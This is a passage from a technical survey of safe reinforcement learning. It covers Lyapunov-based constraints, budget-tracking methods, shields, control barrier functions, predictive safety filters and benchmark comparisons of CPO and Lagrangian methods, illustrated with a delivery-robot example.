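A limit on the total cost of an episode doesn't say what the agent may do at a particular moment. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a separate condition for each state. They borrow from control theory the idea of a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that a stable system never gains. Here the function $L(x)$ acts as an allowance for the cost that the agent may still incur from state $x$ onward. It starts at or below the limit, and the policy must satisfy, at every state,

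$$c(x) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,x'}\big[L(x')\big] \le L(x)$$

At each step, the immediate cost plus the expected allowance at the next state can't exceed the current allowance. Adding these inequalities over an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most $L(x_0)$, which is within the limit.

Constructing $L$ requires a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already satisfies the constraint. The method takes the baseline's expected future cost from each state and adds the unused part of the limit. The simplest version spreads the unused part evenly over the expected number of steps, so each step gets $(d - J_C(\pi_B))/\mathbb{E}[T]$.

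The robot's baseline can be the original dry route, with no slips and 8 steps, so each step gets $0.1/8 = 0.0125$. After one step on the dry route the allowance is $7 \times 0.0125 = 0.0875$. After one step on the short route it is $0.2 + 3 \times 0.0125 = 0.2375$. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, the condition at the start is

$$0.2375\,p + 0.0875\,(1-p) \le 0.1$$

and $p$ can be at most 1/12. The robot adopts this policy, makes it the new baseline and repeats the calculation. Each update closes a sixth of the remaining gap to the coin toss, so $p$ goes from 0.08 to 0.15 to 0.21 and approaches 0.5 without ever passing it. The Lagrangian robot, by contrast, spent its first 20 rounds above the limit.

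Chow and colleagues prove that, for finite problems with known dynamics, every policy in such a sequence is feasible if the first one is. They can't guarantee that the sequence reaches the best feasible policy unless the baseline is already close to it. They tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid where the agent could cross obstacles at most five times on average. With a known model, their policy-iteration algorithm produced feasible policies that performed well at every obstacle density. Earlier conservative methods also produced feasible policies but barely improved on the baseline, while Lagrangian training began to violate the limit as obstacles became denser. Without a model, the agents started from random policies, so the proof didn't apply. Even so, once they found a safe policy, the later ones stayed safe.

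A real robot has infinitely many states, so it can't check a condition at each one. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, by Chow, Nachum and colleagues, offers two ways to avoid this problem. The first averages the condition over sampled states, and with a simple choice of allowance it becomes CPO's constraint. The second adds a layer to the network that moves each proposed action just far enough to satisfy an approximate version of the condition. The researchers state that their algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" because, like CPO and projection-based CPO, they don't account for errors in the learned functions.

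They also trained agents to navigate a simulated building with a limit on total collision energy, and every algorithm ended up above the limit. They still put one of the policies on a 150-kilogram robot, which drove 500 metres through an office and avoided furniture and people. It wobbled as it hadn't in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor.

### Carrying the remaining budget

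CPO and the Lyapunov methods are designed only to limit expected cost. An agent can satisfy a stronger guarantee if it knows how much cost it has already incurred.

Suppose the robot makes ten trips a day and is allowed to slip once a day. If the limit applies to the average number of slips, the robot tosses its coin before every trip and earns 40 per day, but it slips more than once on 26 percent of days. A robot that counts its slips can take the short route until it slips, then the dry route for the rest of the day. It never slips twice in a day and earns 37.9 per day on average.

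Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add this count to the state as a remaining budget $z$, which starts at $d$:

$$z_{t+1} = (z_t - c_t)/\gamma_c$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. At $\gamma_c = 1$, the value used in the experiments, each cost is simply subtracted from $z$. Once $z$ falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty at every step in place of its normal reward. With an infinite penalty, the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability one, if any policy can. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on the modified problem.

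In practice the penalty must be finite, and the theory guarantees only that the optimal values converge as the penalty grows. In one task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but they became more common again at 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons. On a pendulum task, three algorithms with the budget in the state kept every test episode within it, while CPO and Lagrangian methods did not. Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability one, but each result comes from 500 episodes. Even if the episodes were independent, seeing no violations would be compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.6 percent. On a harder navigation task, a few episodes did go over budget. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

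Several 2026 papers build on this idea. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, penalise only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget. They also vary the starting budget during training, so that a user can choose it afterwards within the trained range. Their comparison on a simulated car task with a budget of 25 separates the effect of the budget from that of the constraint:

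| What the agent tracks and constrains | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget in the state, limit on average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% |
| Budget in the state, limit on average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% |
| Budget in the state, limit on the excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Budget in the state, limit on the excess, starting budget varied in training | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% |

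Adding the budget to the state had little effect when the constraint still applied to the average. Constraining the excess in each episode produced the improvement but lost some reward. If the expected excess were exactly zero, no episode would go over budget, but the algorithm tolerates a small excess and learns from imperfect estimates. Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge having no theoretical analysis of how close the algorithm gets to zero expected excess.

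Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limit the *probability* that an episode's cost exceeds $\ell$. They use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds this probability using only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost:

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2} \qquad \text{for } \mu < \ell$$

To estimate the variance step by step, the agent's state must include the cost accumulated so far, because a given cost adds more to the squared total when the accumulated cost is already high. The inequality is conservative because it holds for every distribution. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 2 percent, the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

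With that 2 percent target, their method exceeded the limit in 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6 percent of episodes on three simulated tasks. CPO, adapted to constrain the same probability, exceeded it in 3.0, 6.0 and 4.1 percent. The safer policies earned much less reward, 81 against CPO's 203 on the first task and 4.0 against 12.1 on the second. The proof also keeps CPO's factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the theorem does not guarantee the measured violation rates.

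In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), the agent learns only from recorded data, and its remaining budget determines which actions it may take. At least one action is permitted for every combination of state and budget from which the agent can remain safe.

### What the proofs assume

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee if they hold |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Feasible current policy; exact costs and advantages; exact solution of each update | Average cost exceeds the limit by no more than the bound after each update |
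| Projection-based CPO | As for CPO, but the current policy may be infeasible | As for CPO, with a larger bound if the current policy is over the limit |
| Lyapunov policy iteration | Feasible baseline; finite problem; known dynamics | Average cost within the limit for every policy in the sequence |
| Sauté RL | Observed, non-negative costs; some policy that never exceeds the budget; infinite penalty; optimal policy found | No episode over budget after training |
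| Cantelli-constrained CPO | Bounded costs; exact means and variances; a solution to each update that meets the stricter constraint | Bounded excess over the Cantelli constraint after each update |
| Utility-constrained policies | A sensible range of budgets, chosen before training | No proof that the trained policy meets the constraint |

A feasible starting policy is easy to find if the agent can stand still without incurring any cost, or if the designer already knows about the dry route. Chow and colleagues suggest starting from the policy with the lowest possible cost, but an agent that doesn't know the dynamics would first have to learn that policy, and could cause harm in the process.

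Accurate cost estimates are harder to obtain. Tangri and Calliess note that neither their bound nor CPO's accounts for estimation error. CPO's humanoid collected 50,000 steps per update in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so an update could use as few as 50 episodes. If the delivery robot estimated its slip rate from 50 trips, a policy that slips on 15 percent of trips would appear to meet the 10 percent limit about 22 percent of the time. Errors in the cost critic also matter. Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of their advantage estimator exaggerated how strongly the cost responded to policy changes, which led CPO to take unsafe steps with the more complex robots.

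## How do shields and safety filters prevent violations at every step?

Constrained updates change what the agent learns, so an agent that has learned badly can still cause harm. Because a safety filter checks each action separately, it can protect even an untrained agent that proposes random actions. But an action can be harmless now and make harm unavoidable later. A car driving fast toward a cliff violates no constraint until it goes over, so a filter has to slow it down while it still has room to stop.

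### Computing a shield

A shield is a safety filter that a program computes from a formal rule and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save energy. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time.

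The designer writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. $G$ means "at every step from now on" and $X$ means "at the next step":

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100) \\
& \wedge\; G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big) \\
& \wedge\; G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big)
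\end{aligned}
$$

The second line requires a valve that closes at the next step to stay closed for the two steps after that. The method accepts any rule whose violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The tank eventually fills" does not qualify, because no matter how long the tank has stayed half empty, it might still fill later.

The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states. It can leave out whatever doesn't affect the rule, such as the heater's energy use, but it must include everything that the water level might do. It lists possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. A program then computes the shield:

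1. It translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of what matters for the rule, such as how long ago the valve last moved.
2. It combines the automaton with the abstraction into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. In each round, the environment picks any water level that the abstraction allows, and the controller picks a valve setting. The controller loses if the rule is ever broken.
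3. It finds the winning region, which contains every state from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
4. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that lead back into the winning region under every possible outcome.

The shield for the tank prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, which would raise the level from 93 to 99. The agent also may not close the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before it can open the valve again. Both limits follow from looking ahead and are not written into the rule.

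Now suppose the delivery robot's rule is that it must never slip. The abstraction gives two possible outcomes for crossing the wet patch, and the environment can always pick the slip. If the corridor is too narrow to turn round in, every state on the short route is losing, so the shield blocks that route at the fork. The robot can take only the dry route, which earns 2 per trip, half as much as with the coin toss. The shield doesn't use the slip probability of 0.2, so it would also block a patch that caused one slip in a million crossings.

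### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or check its choices afterward and replace unsafe ones. In the second case, the agent may rank actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. Because the agent doesn't need information about the shield, a designer can add one after training and, in principle, change the shield's rule later.

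An agent with a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself, because the shield replaces them with safe ones that can earn a good reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalising the agent for each correction but note that its final policy might still choose unsafe actions. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

They prove that the shield enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. But if the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, this counts as a win for the controller in the game, and the proof doesn't cover what happens afterward.

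In one of their experiments, an agent learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which walls were within 60 pixels of the car, and a program computed the shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In a grid world, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, but a shielded agent did. These are small problems, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that the computation needed to build such a shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of discrete states.

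### Shields that allow some risk

Many environments have no action that is entirely safe. A robot that shares corridors with other vehicles always runs some risk of a collision, so a shield that ruled out every possible collision might leave it nothing to do. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) compare actions by their risk instead. They assume that the designer can describe the other agents' behaviour with probabilities. For each corridor that the agent could enter next, their program computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps. The shield blocks an action with risk $p$ if

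$$\delta\, p > p_{\min}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the risk of the safest action and $\delta$ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk. If the safest corridor has a 1 percent risk, it may enter one with 2 percent but not one with 3 percent.

This relative threshold always leaves at least one action, whereas a fixed ceiling on risk can leave none. However, the relative threshold doesn't limit the absolute risk. If the safest corridor has a 40 percent chance of a collision, the agent may enter it, and with $\delta = 0.5$ it may also enter a corridor with an 80 percent chance. The delivery robot's safest route has no risk, so any $\delta$ above zero blocks the short route. A fixed ceiling doesn't produce the coin toss either, because it blocks the short route on every trip if it is below 0.2 and allows it on every trip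 otherwise.

The program looks only a limited number of steps ahead, because over an endless run the probability of at least one violation is often 1, and errors in the model add up. It analyses each decision while the agent is travelling to the next junction. In a two-player version of the computer game Snake, it could look 17 steps ahead in under a second, even in the worst case. For a similar game, an earlier method that analysed every situation in advance took about six hours to look 10 steps ahead. With a 15-step shield, the learning agent never lost through a collision and won about 96 percent of its games after training, compared with 54 percent without the shield. The probabilities that this shield calculates do not cover violations that occur more than 15 steps ahead.

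Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, apply the check to the agent's action probabilities rather than to single actions. Their method, ProSh, has no formal rule and no model of the environment, so it is a shield only in a loose sense. The agent carries a risk budget $x$, the expected cost it may still incur. A cost critic estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. If the agent's proposed mixture of actions would need an average budget $t$ larger than $x$, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, $q_{\min}$. Without discounting, it does so with probability

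$$\lambda = \frac{t - x}{t - q_{\min}}$$

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.1 and proposes to take the short route every time. Then $t$ is 0.2 and $q_{\min}$ is 0, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. The shield changes the proposal so that the robot takes the short route with probability 0.5, which is the best policy for the original problem. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar example to argue for their method, in which the optimal policy chooses each of two actions with equal probability but a classic shield blocks one of them.

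ProSh gives only an expected-cost guarantee, which depends on the accuracy of the critic. If the critic's largest error over all states and actions is $\Delta$, the expected cost is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting budget and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2. Early in training the error can be much larger, because an agent that has never crossed a wet patch has no data about how often it slips there. A designer can compensate by setting the starting budget below the real limit.

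In tests of ProSh on six simulated tasks, with three runs each, the average cost stayed under the limit throughout training in two running tasks and after a few steps in two circling tasks. In two harder tasks, where a robot had to reach goals among hazards, the average stayed under the limit, but the average plus one standard deviation did not. The proof that ProSh can reach the best feasible return covers only environments without randomness.

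### Why checking one step at a time is enough

A shield never plans a whole trip, yet the classic version prevents violations forever. Krasowski and colleagues give the general reason, which applies to every filter with a hard guarantee. They count an action as verified if every state that could follow it meets two conditions:

- the state satisfies the safety rule
- at least one verified action is available there

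If the agent starts in a state with a verified action and takes only verified actions, it stays safe until the end of the episode. This follows by induction, because each verified action leads to a safe state that also has a verified action. The last state of an episode must be safe but doesn't need a verified action.

States with a verified action form an invariant safe set, meaning that some choice of actions can always keep the system inside it. The winning region of the tank game is one example. The proof doesn't cover states outside the set, so a filter switched on when the car is already too close to the cliff isn't guaranteed to save it.

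A program can find the winning region by going through 602 game states, but a robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values. For such systems, engineers describe the invariant safe set with a function, compute it geometrically, or search for a safe plan at every step.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ assigns a number to each state. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

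$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h$$

The gain $\alpha$ sets how quickly the system may use up its remaining margin $h$. The allowed rate of decrease shrinks as the system approaches the boundary and reaches zero there.

Suppose a robot that directly controls its speed must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. Let $h = x - 0.5$, where $x$ is its distance from the wall in metres. A safety filter with a gain of 1 per second limits the robot's speed toward the wall to $h$ m/s. The robot may approach at up to 1 m/s from 1.5 m away and up to 0.2 m/s from 0.7 m away, and it must stop at 0.5 m. If the agent proposes 0.8 m/s at 0.7 m, the filter lowers the speed to 0.2 m/s. If the agent proposes to back away, the filter changes nothing.

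Even if the agent always moves at the highest permitted speed, the margin shrinks as $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-t}$. A robot that starts 1.5 m from the wall is 0.87 m away after one second and 0.55 m away after three, but it never reaches 0.5 m. A gain of 2 would let it approach twice as fast at every distance.

For more complex machines, engineers usually assume that the action $a$ enters the equations of motion linearly:

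$$\dot s = m(s) + b(s)\,a, \qquad \nabla h(s)\cdot\big(m(s) + b(s)\,a\big) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

Here $\dot s$ is the rate at which the state changes, $m$ describes how the system moves on its own, and $b$ describes the effect of the action. The constraint is then linear in $a$, so finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

The hard part is finding $h$. Suppose the robot can't set its speed directly and can brake at no more than 0.5 m/s². At 1.5 m from the wall and 1 m/s, it satisfies the condition. But even at full braking, it is still moving at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.75 m away, where the limit is 0.25 m/s. The filter then requires more braking than the robot can deliver. A suitable $h$ for this robot has to subtract its stopping distance, which gives $h = x - 0.5 - v^2$ for an approach speed of $v$. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro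 Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) lists among the method's weaknesses that a barrier function doesn't automatically account for what the motors can do. Krasowski and colleagues add that a suitable $h$ is especially hard to find when obstacles move, and that the work of finding one can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

The condition also assumes continuous time, but a computer updates its commands at intervals. If the first robot recalculated its speed only every two seconds, it could set off at 1 m/s from 1.5 m away from the wall and hit it before the next update.

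### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state the system could be in a given time after taking a given action, under any disturbance the model allows. The filter accepts the action if the whole set lies within an invariant safe set.

Suppose the speed-controlled robot is 0.7 m from the wall and the proposed action is to approach at 0.2 m/s for half a second, while the floor may add or subtract up to 0.1 m/s. The robot will end up between 0.55 and 0.65 m away, so the filter accepts the action. At 0.4 m/s, it would end up between 0.45 and 0.55 m away. The filter rejects this action because the robot could end up too close, even though it might well stop at a safe distance.

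With more variables, the interval becomes a many-sided solid. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues describe the safe set by linear inequalities $Cs \le q$ and the reachable set by a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ of directions in which it extends. The action passes if

$$Cc + |CG|\mathbf{1} \le q$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The left side is the centre's value plus the largest possible deviation, so the check covers every point of the solid without testing them one by one.

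An older approach, Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs analysis, treats the disturbance as an opponent, much as shield synthesis treats the environment. It can handle safe sets of any shape, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables. Even a drone that moves only in a vertical plane has six: two for position, two for velocity, and its tilt and rate of tilt. Methods based on simple solids can describe fewer shapes, but the computation they need usually grows only polynomially.

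### Predictive filters

A predictive filter plans a few actions ahead at each step instead of computing a large invariant set in advance. When the agent proposes an action, the filter searches for a short sequence whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The sequence must keep every possible state within the limits and end in a small set of states where a simple backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the filter finds one, the system takes the first action and the filter searches again at the next step. If a later search fails, the system can follow the rest of the last successful plan into the backup controller's set. This fallback plays the same role as the verified action in the induction proof.

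Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used such a filter while training a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The filter looked 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. They made the permitted area 5 percent smaller than the figure, so the drone couldn't track it exactly without breaking a limit. They also started episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan, and penalised the agent according to how much the filter changed its actions.

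With all three measures, the drone violated a constraint in 0.22 percent of training steps. Without them, it did so in 67.0 to 82.8 percent, depending on the penalty for violations. A search with strict limits sometimes has no solution, so the researchers let the filter exceed the limits with a penalty, which led to the remaining violations. The filter therefore always returns an answer, but it loses the hard guarantee that predictive filters have in theory. In tests after training, with the filter still on, the drone violated no constraints.

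When the researchers removed the filter, every version of the agent violated the limits again. Some agents also depended on the filter to fly at all. With a penalty weight of 1 on corrections, the agent scored 214 out of a possible 250 with the filter and 31 without it. With a weight of 10, it scored about 211 with or without the filter, though it still broke the limits when the filter was off. Each training step took roughly five times as long with the filter, but the agent needed fewer steps to learn.

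Training with the filter also reduced chattering, a side effect in which the agent repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter corrects it, making the drone jerk. Agents trained this way had a rate of change in motor commands up to 75 percent lower than agents that had trained without any filter or penalty and used the filter only in the final tests.

### Moving along the constraint surface

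ATACOM ("Acting on the Tangent space of the Constraint Manifold") changes the actions available to the agent so that it can't easily leave the permitted region, as its developers describe in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021). The states that satisfy the constraints form a surface, and the agent may choose only motions that run along it. An object on a sphere, for example, stays on the sphere as long as its velocity is always tangent to it. To handle a limit such as a maximum joint angle, which defines a region rather than a surface, the method adds a variable that measures how much room is left before the limit.

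A real controller moves in short straight steps, so it drifts off the surface. On a circle with a radius of 1 m, ten tangent steps of 10 cm move an object about 5 cm outside the circle, and twenty steps of 5 cm move it about 2.5 cm outside. ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the robot back toward the surface. Its developers tested it on simulated air hockey, with a simple planar robot and a model of an industrial arm. They report small violations that they can reduce but not eliminate.

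The method requires a model of the robot and constraints that the designer can write as smooth functions of quantities the robot controls. It also lacks the look-ahead of an invariant safe set. The developers compare the remaining danger to that of prey that avoids each predator at every step but still ends up surrounded and trapped.

### Replacing, projecting or masking actions

Whichever method decides which actions are safe, a filter also needs a way to deal with unsafe proposals. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on reinforcement learning with hard guarantees in both training and operation, and sorted them into three groups:

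- **Action replacement** discards an unsafe action and substitutes a safe one, either a random choice from the safe set or the output of a backup controller.
- **Action projection** substitutes the nearest safe action. Filters with barrier functions and predictive filters usually work this way.
- **Action masking** lets the agent choose only from safe actions in the first place.

Replacing each unsafe action with a random safe one spreads the agent's exploration across the safe set. Projection instead moves every unsafe action to the edge of that set, so exploration concentrates there.

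Krasowski and colleagues compared the three using the same invariant safe set on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane. They trained five standard learning algorithms ten times each, with random disturbances on the drone that stayed within a known bound. The table gives drone results for four of the algorithms over 30 test episodes after training. Rewards closer to zero are better.

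| Algorithm | Reward without filter | Violation rate without filter | Reward with replacement | Reward with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| SAC | −0.88 | 0.96 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

Every filtered agent had a violation rate of zero. This confirms that the filters work as designed, but it doesn't test the model, because the simulated disturbances never exceeded the bound the filter assumed. In three of the four rows, filtering also greatly improved the reward. PPO with discrete actions needed no filter by the end of training, and projection made its reward worse. On the pendulum, the choice hardly affected the reward. With TD3, for instance, every version finished with an average reward between −0.09 and −0.07.

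Despite being crude, replacement performed best on average over the five algorithms. One reason is that projection chooses actions on the edge of the safe set, which often lead to states with few safe actions, so the filter has to step in again. With SAC, projection changed 52 percent of the agent's actions and replacement only 5 percent. Small rounding errors could also leave the projection problem without a solution. Masking gave the best reward with TD3, −0.16, but the researchers' version for continuous actions works only if the safe actions form a box centred in the full range of actions.

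PPO performs worse when it records the filter's substitute action as its own, because it is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy. With continuous actions and random replacement, the filter had to change 86 percent of PPO's actions when PPO recorded the substitutes, compared with 23 percent when it recorded its original proposals. Adding a small penalty for each correction lowered the 23 percent to 10 percent and raised the reward from −0.39 to −0.28. The filter still enforces safety, so a badly chosen penalty weight can lower the reward but can't cause a violation.

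### What the filter has to know

All of these hard guarantees depend on a model of the dynamics. An agent can't learn the dynamics safely without any prior knowledge. Suppose a robot has to go through one of two identical doors, and one of them opens onto a stairwell. Nothing the robot has observed shows which one, so no algorithm can guarantee that it picks the safe door. A stairwell sensor or the option to stand still would help, but someone would have to know in advance that the sensor works or that standing still is safe. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of shielding and argue that it is unavoidable wherever the set of safe actions depends on the state.

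The model can be much simpler than reality, but Krasowski and colleagues require it to cover both randomness in the system and what the designer doesn't know about it. Suppose the designer of the wall-avoiding robot assumes that an uneven floor can push it toward the wall at up to 0.1 m/s. The filter subtracts 0.1 from the permitted speed, so the robot may approach at up to $h - 0.1$. If the real push can reach 0.3 m/s, the robot may drift to within about 0.3 m of the wall, even though the filter works as designed.

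Engineers can check a model against recorded behaviour, but recordings don't include everything that could happen. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far a real drone departed from their model's predictions in flight. The largest error was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they set the filter's bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. This kept the filter usable, but some errors they had observed exceeded the bound, so the hard guarantee no longer fully applied. If the disturbance has no upper bound, as in a model with Gaussian noise, a filter can generally offer only a high-probability guarantee. Some filters revise their model as data arrive, but a hard guarantee still needs a bound that is correct from the first step.

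The behavior of other road users is even harder to bound. A car can't rule out that another driver will swerve into it, so Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the rule to "legal safety", which doesn't count unavoidable accidents that others cause. The proof then shows only that the car won't be at fault in an accident, so people can still be hurt.

Widening the model makes the guarantee more reliable but restricts the agent more. If the designer of the wall-avoiding robot allows for a push of 0.5 m/s, the filter stops it 1 m from the wall, twice the required distance. If the same condition applied to both walls of a corridor less than 2 m wide, no sideways speed would pass the check, even on a level floor. Könighofer and colleagues warn that coarse abstractions can likewise make a shield so restrictive that the agent can't explore properly or find its best policy.

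If the model's bounds are too loose, no shield exists. In the tank example, water flows in at at least 1 litre per second when the valve is open and flows out at no more than 1, so opening the valve keeps the level from falling. If the designer knew only that the outflow is at most 1.5 litres per second, the environment in the game could drain the tank even with the valve open. The controller would have no winning region, and the designer would have to measure the flow more precisely or accept a weaker guarantee.

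## Do stronger guarantees mean fewer violations in experiments?

Safety filters had no violations in Krasowski and colleagues' pendulum and drone tests, where disturbances stayed within the bounds the filters assumed. Such filters need a model of the dynamics, which the most widely used benchmarks don't give the agent, so researchers mostly use those benchmarks to compare methods that limit expected cost. Among these methods, those with stronger theoretical guarantees have often had more violations.

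### The test beds

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. Its three robots are Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot can move to a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. In CarGoal, for example, Car drives to a series of goals.

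The robots must avoid circular danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. There are 18 tasks in total, counting two levels of difficulty that differ in how many of these objects are present. The simulator rearranges the objects before every episode, so an agent can't rely on a memorised path.

At each step, the cost is 1 if the robot is doing anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, which allows an agent to be unsafe 2.5 percent of the time on average. Users of the software can choose their own limit, but 25 has become the usual choice.

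Ray and colleagues measure the average return and average cost of the final policy. They also measure harm done during training, using the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. They concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor, has similar navigation tasks and adds running tasks, in which simulated animals and humanoids earn reward for moving forward but incur a cost for exceeding a speed limit. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds drones, robot arms and "ghosts", which are danger zones that move toward the robot. It defines 72 test tasks and sets the target cost to zero.

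### CPO against Lagrangian methods

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO. One of them, Achiam, was also the first author of the CPO paper, whose experiments had favoured CPO over a Lagrangian method. The table shows the new results, averaged over all 18 tasks with three training runs per task, and scaled so that PPO without a constraint scores 1. "Excess cost" counts only the cost above the limit.

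| Method | Return | Excess cost of final policy | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost, while CPO removed only about 40 percent. The last column is more surprising. CPO's cost rate was about two and a half times that of the Lagrangian methods, even though CPO's theorem covers every policy during training and the Lagrangian methods have no proof for that period. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes the result as overturning an earlier finding.

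The Lagrangian agents gave up a lot of reward for this. With Doggo, they stayed close to the limit but earned at most 5 percent of the unconstrained return, so they were safe largely because they achieved little. CPO earned 55 percent with Doggo, but its excess cost was slightly higher than that of unconstrained PPO.

Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand and warn that better settings may exist. In the original CPO experiments, a learned safety margin had almost fully made up for CPO's approximation errors, but Ray and colleagues left it out. Their comparison may be a little unfair to CPO as its inventors used it, although the margin isn't part of CPO's theorem.

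Zhao and colleagues found a similar order in four representative tests. Lagrangian-type methods were generally the safest, followed by CPO and its projection-based version. None of these methods reliably reached the target of zero cost. Learned safety layers, which correct each action like a safety filter but use a cost model learned from data, came last overall. One worked well on a drone and a three-jointed arm but did badly on a four-legged ant, where its linear cost model was too inaccurate.

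Zhao and colleagues also conclude that safe methods cope well when ghosts replace stationary danger zones, since most methods' scores improved. But they divide each method's cost by that of unconstrained TRPO, and TRPO's cost rose sharply for every robot with ghosts. A method's score can therefore improve even if it has more violations.

### Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), by Belouadah and colleagues, is a Lagrangian method that reacts faster to violations. It replaces the usual penalty weight $\lambda$ with

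$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max\{0,\,g\}}{\|\nabla g\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $g$ is the amount by which the estimated average cost exceeds the limit, $\|\nabla g\|$ is how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The extra term disappears as soon as the policy is back within its limit.

The formula is derived from the smallest parameter change that would bring the cost back to the limit. If the cost were linear, this change would have length $g/\|\nabla g\|$. Suppose the delivery robot's only parameter is $p$, its probability of taking the short route. If its cost is $0.2p$ in dry weather and $0.3p$ in the rain, removing an excess of 0.06 requires lowering $p$ by 0.3 in dry weather and by 0.2 in the rain. An ordinary Lagrangian update raises the weight by the same amount in both cases.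 The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove.

Belouadah and colleagues prove that the extra term doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem and that a small enough update reduces any violation above a certain size. Unlike CPO, their method has no bound on the cost of each policy during training.

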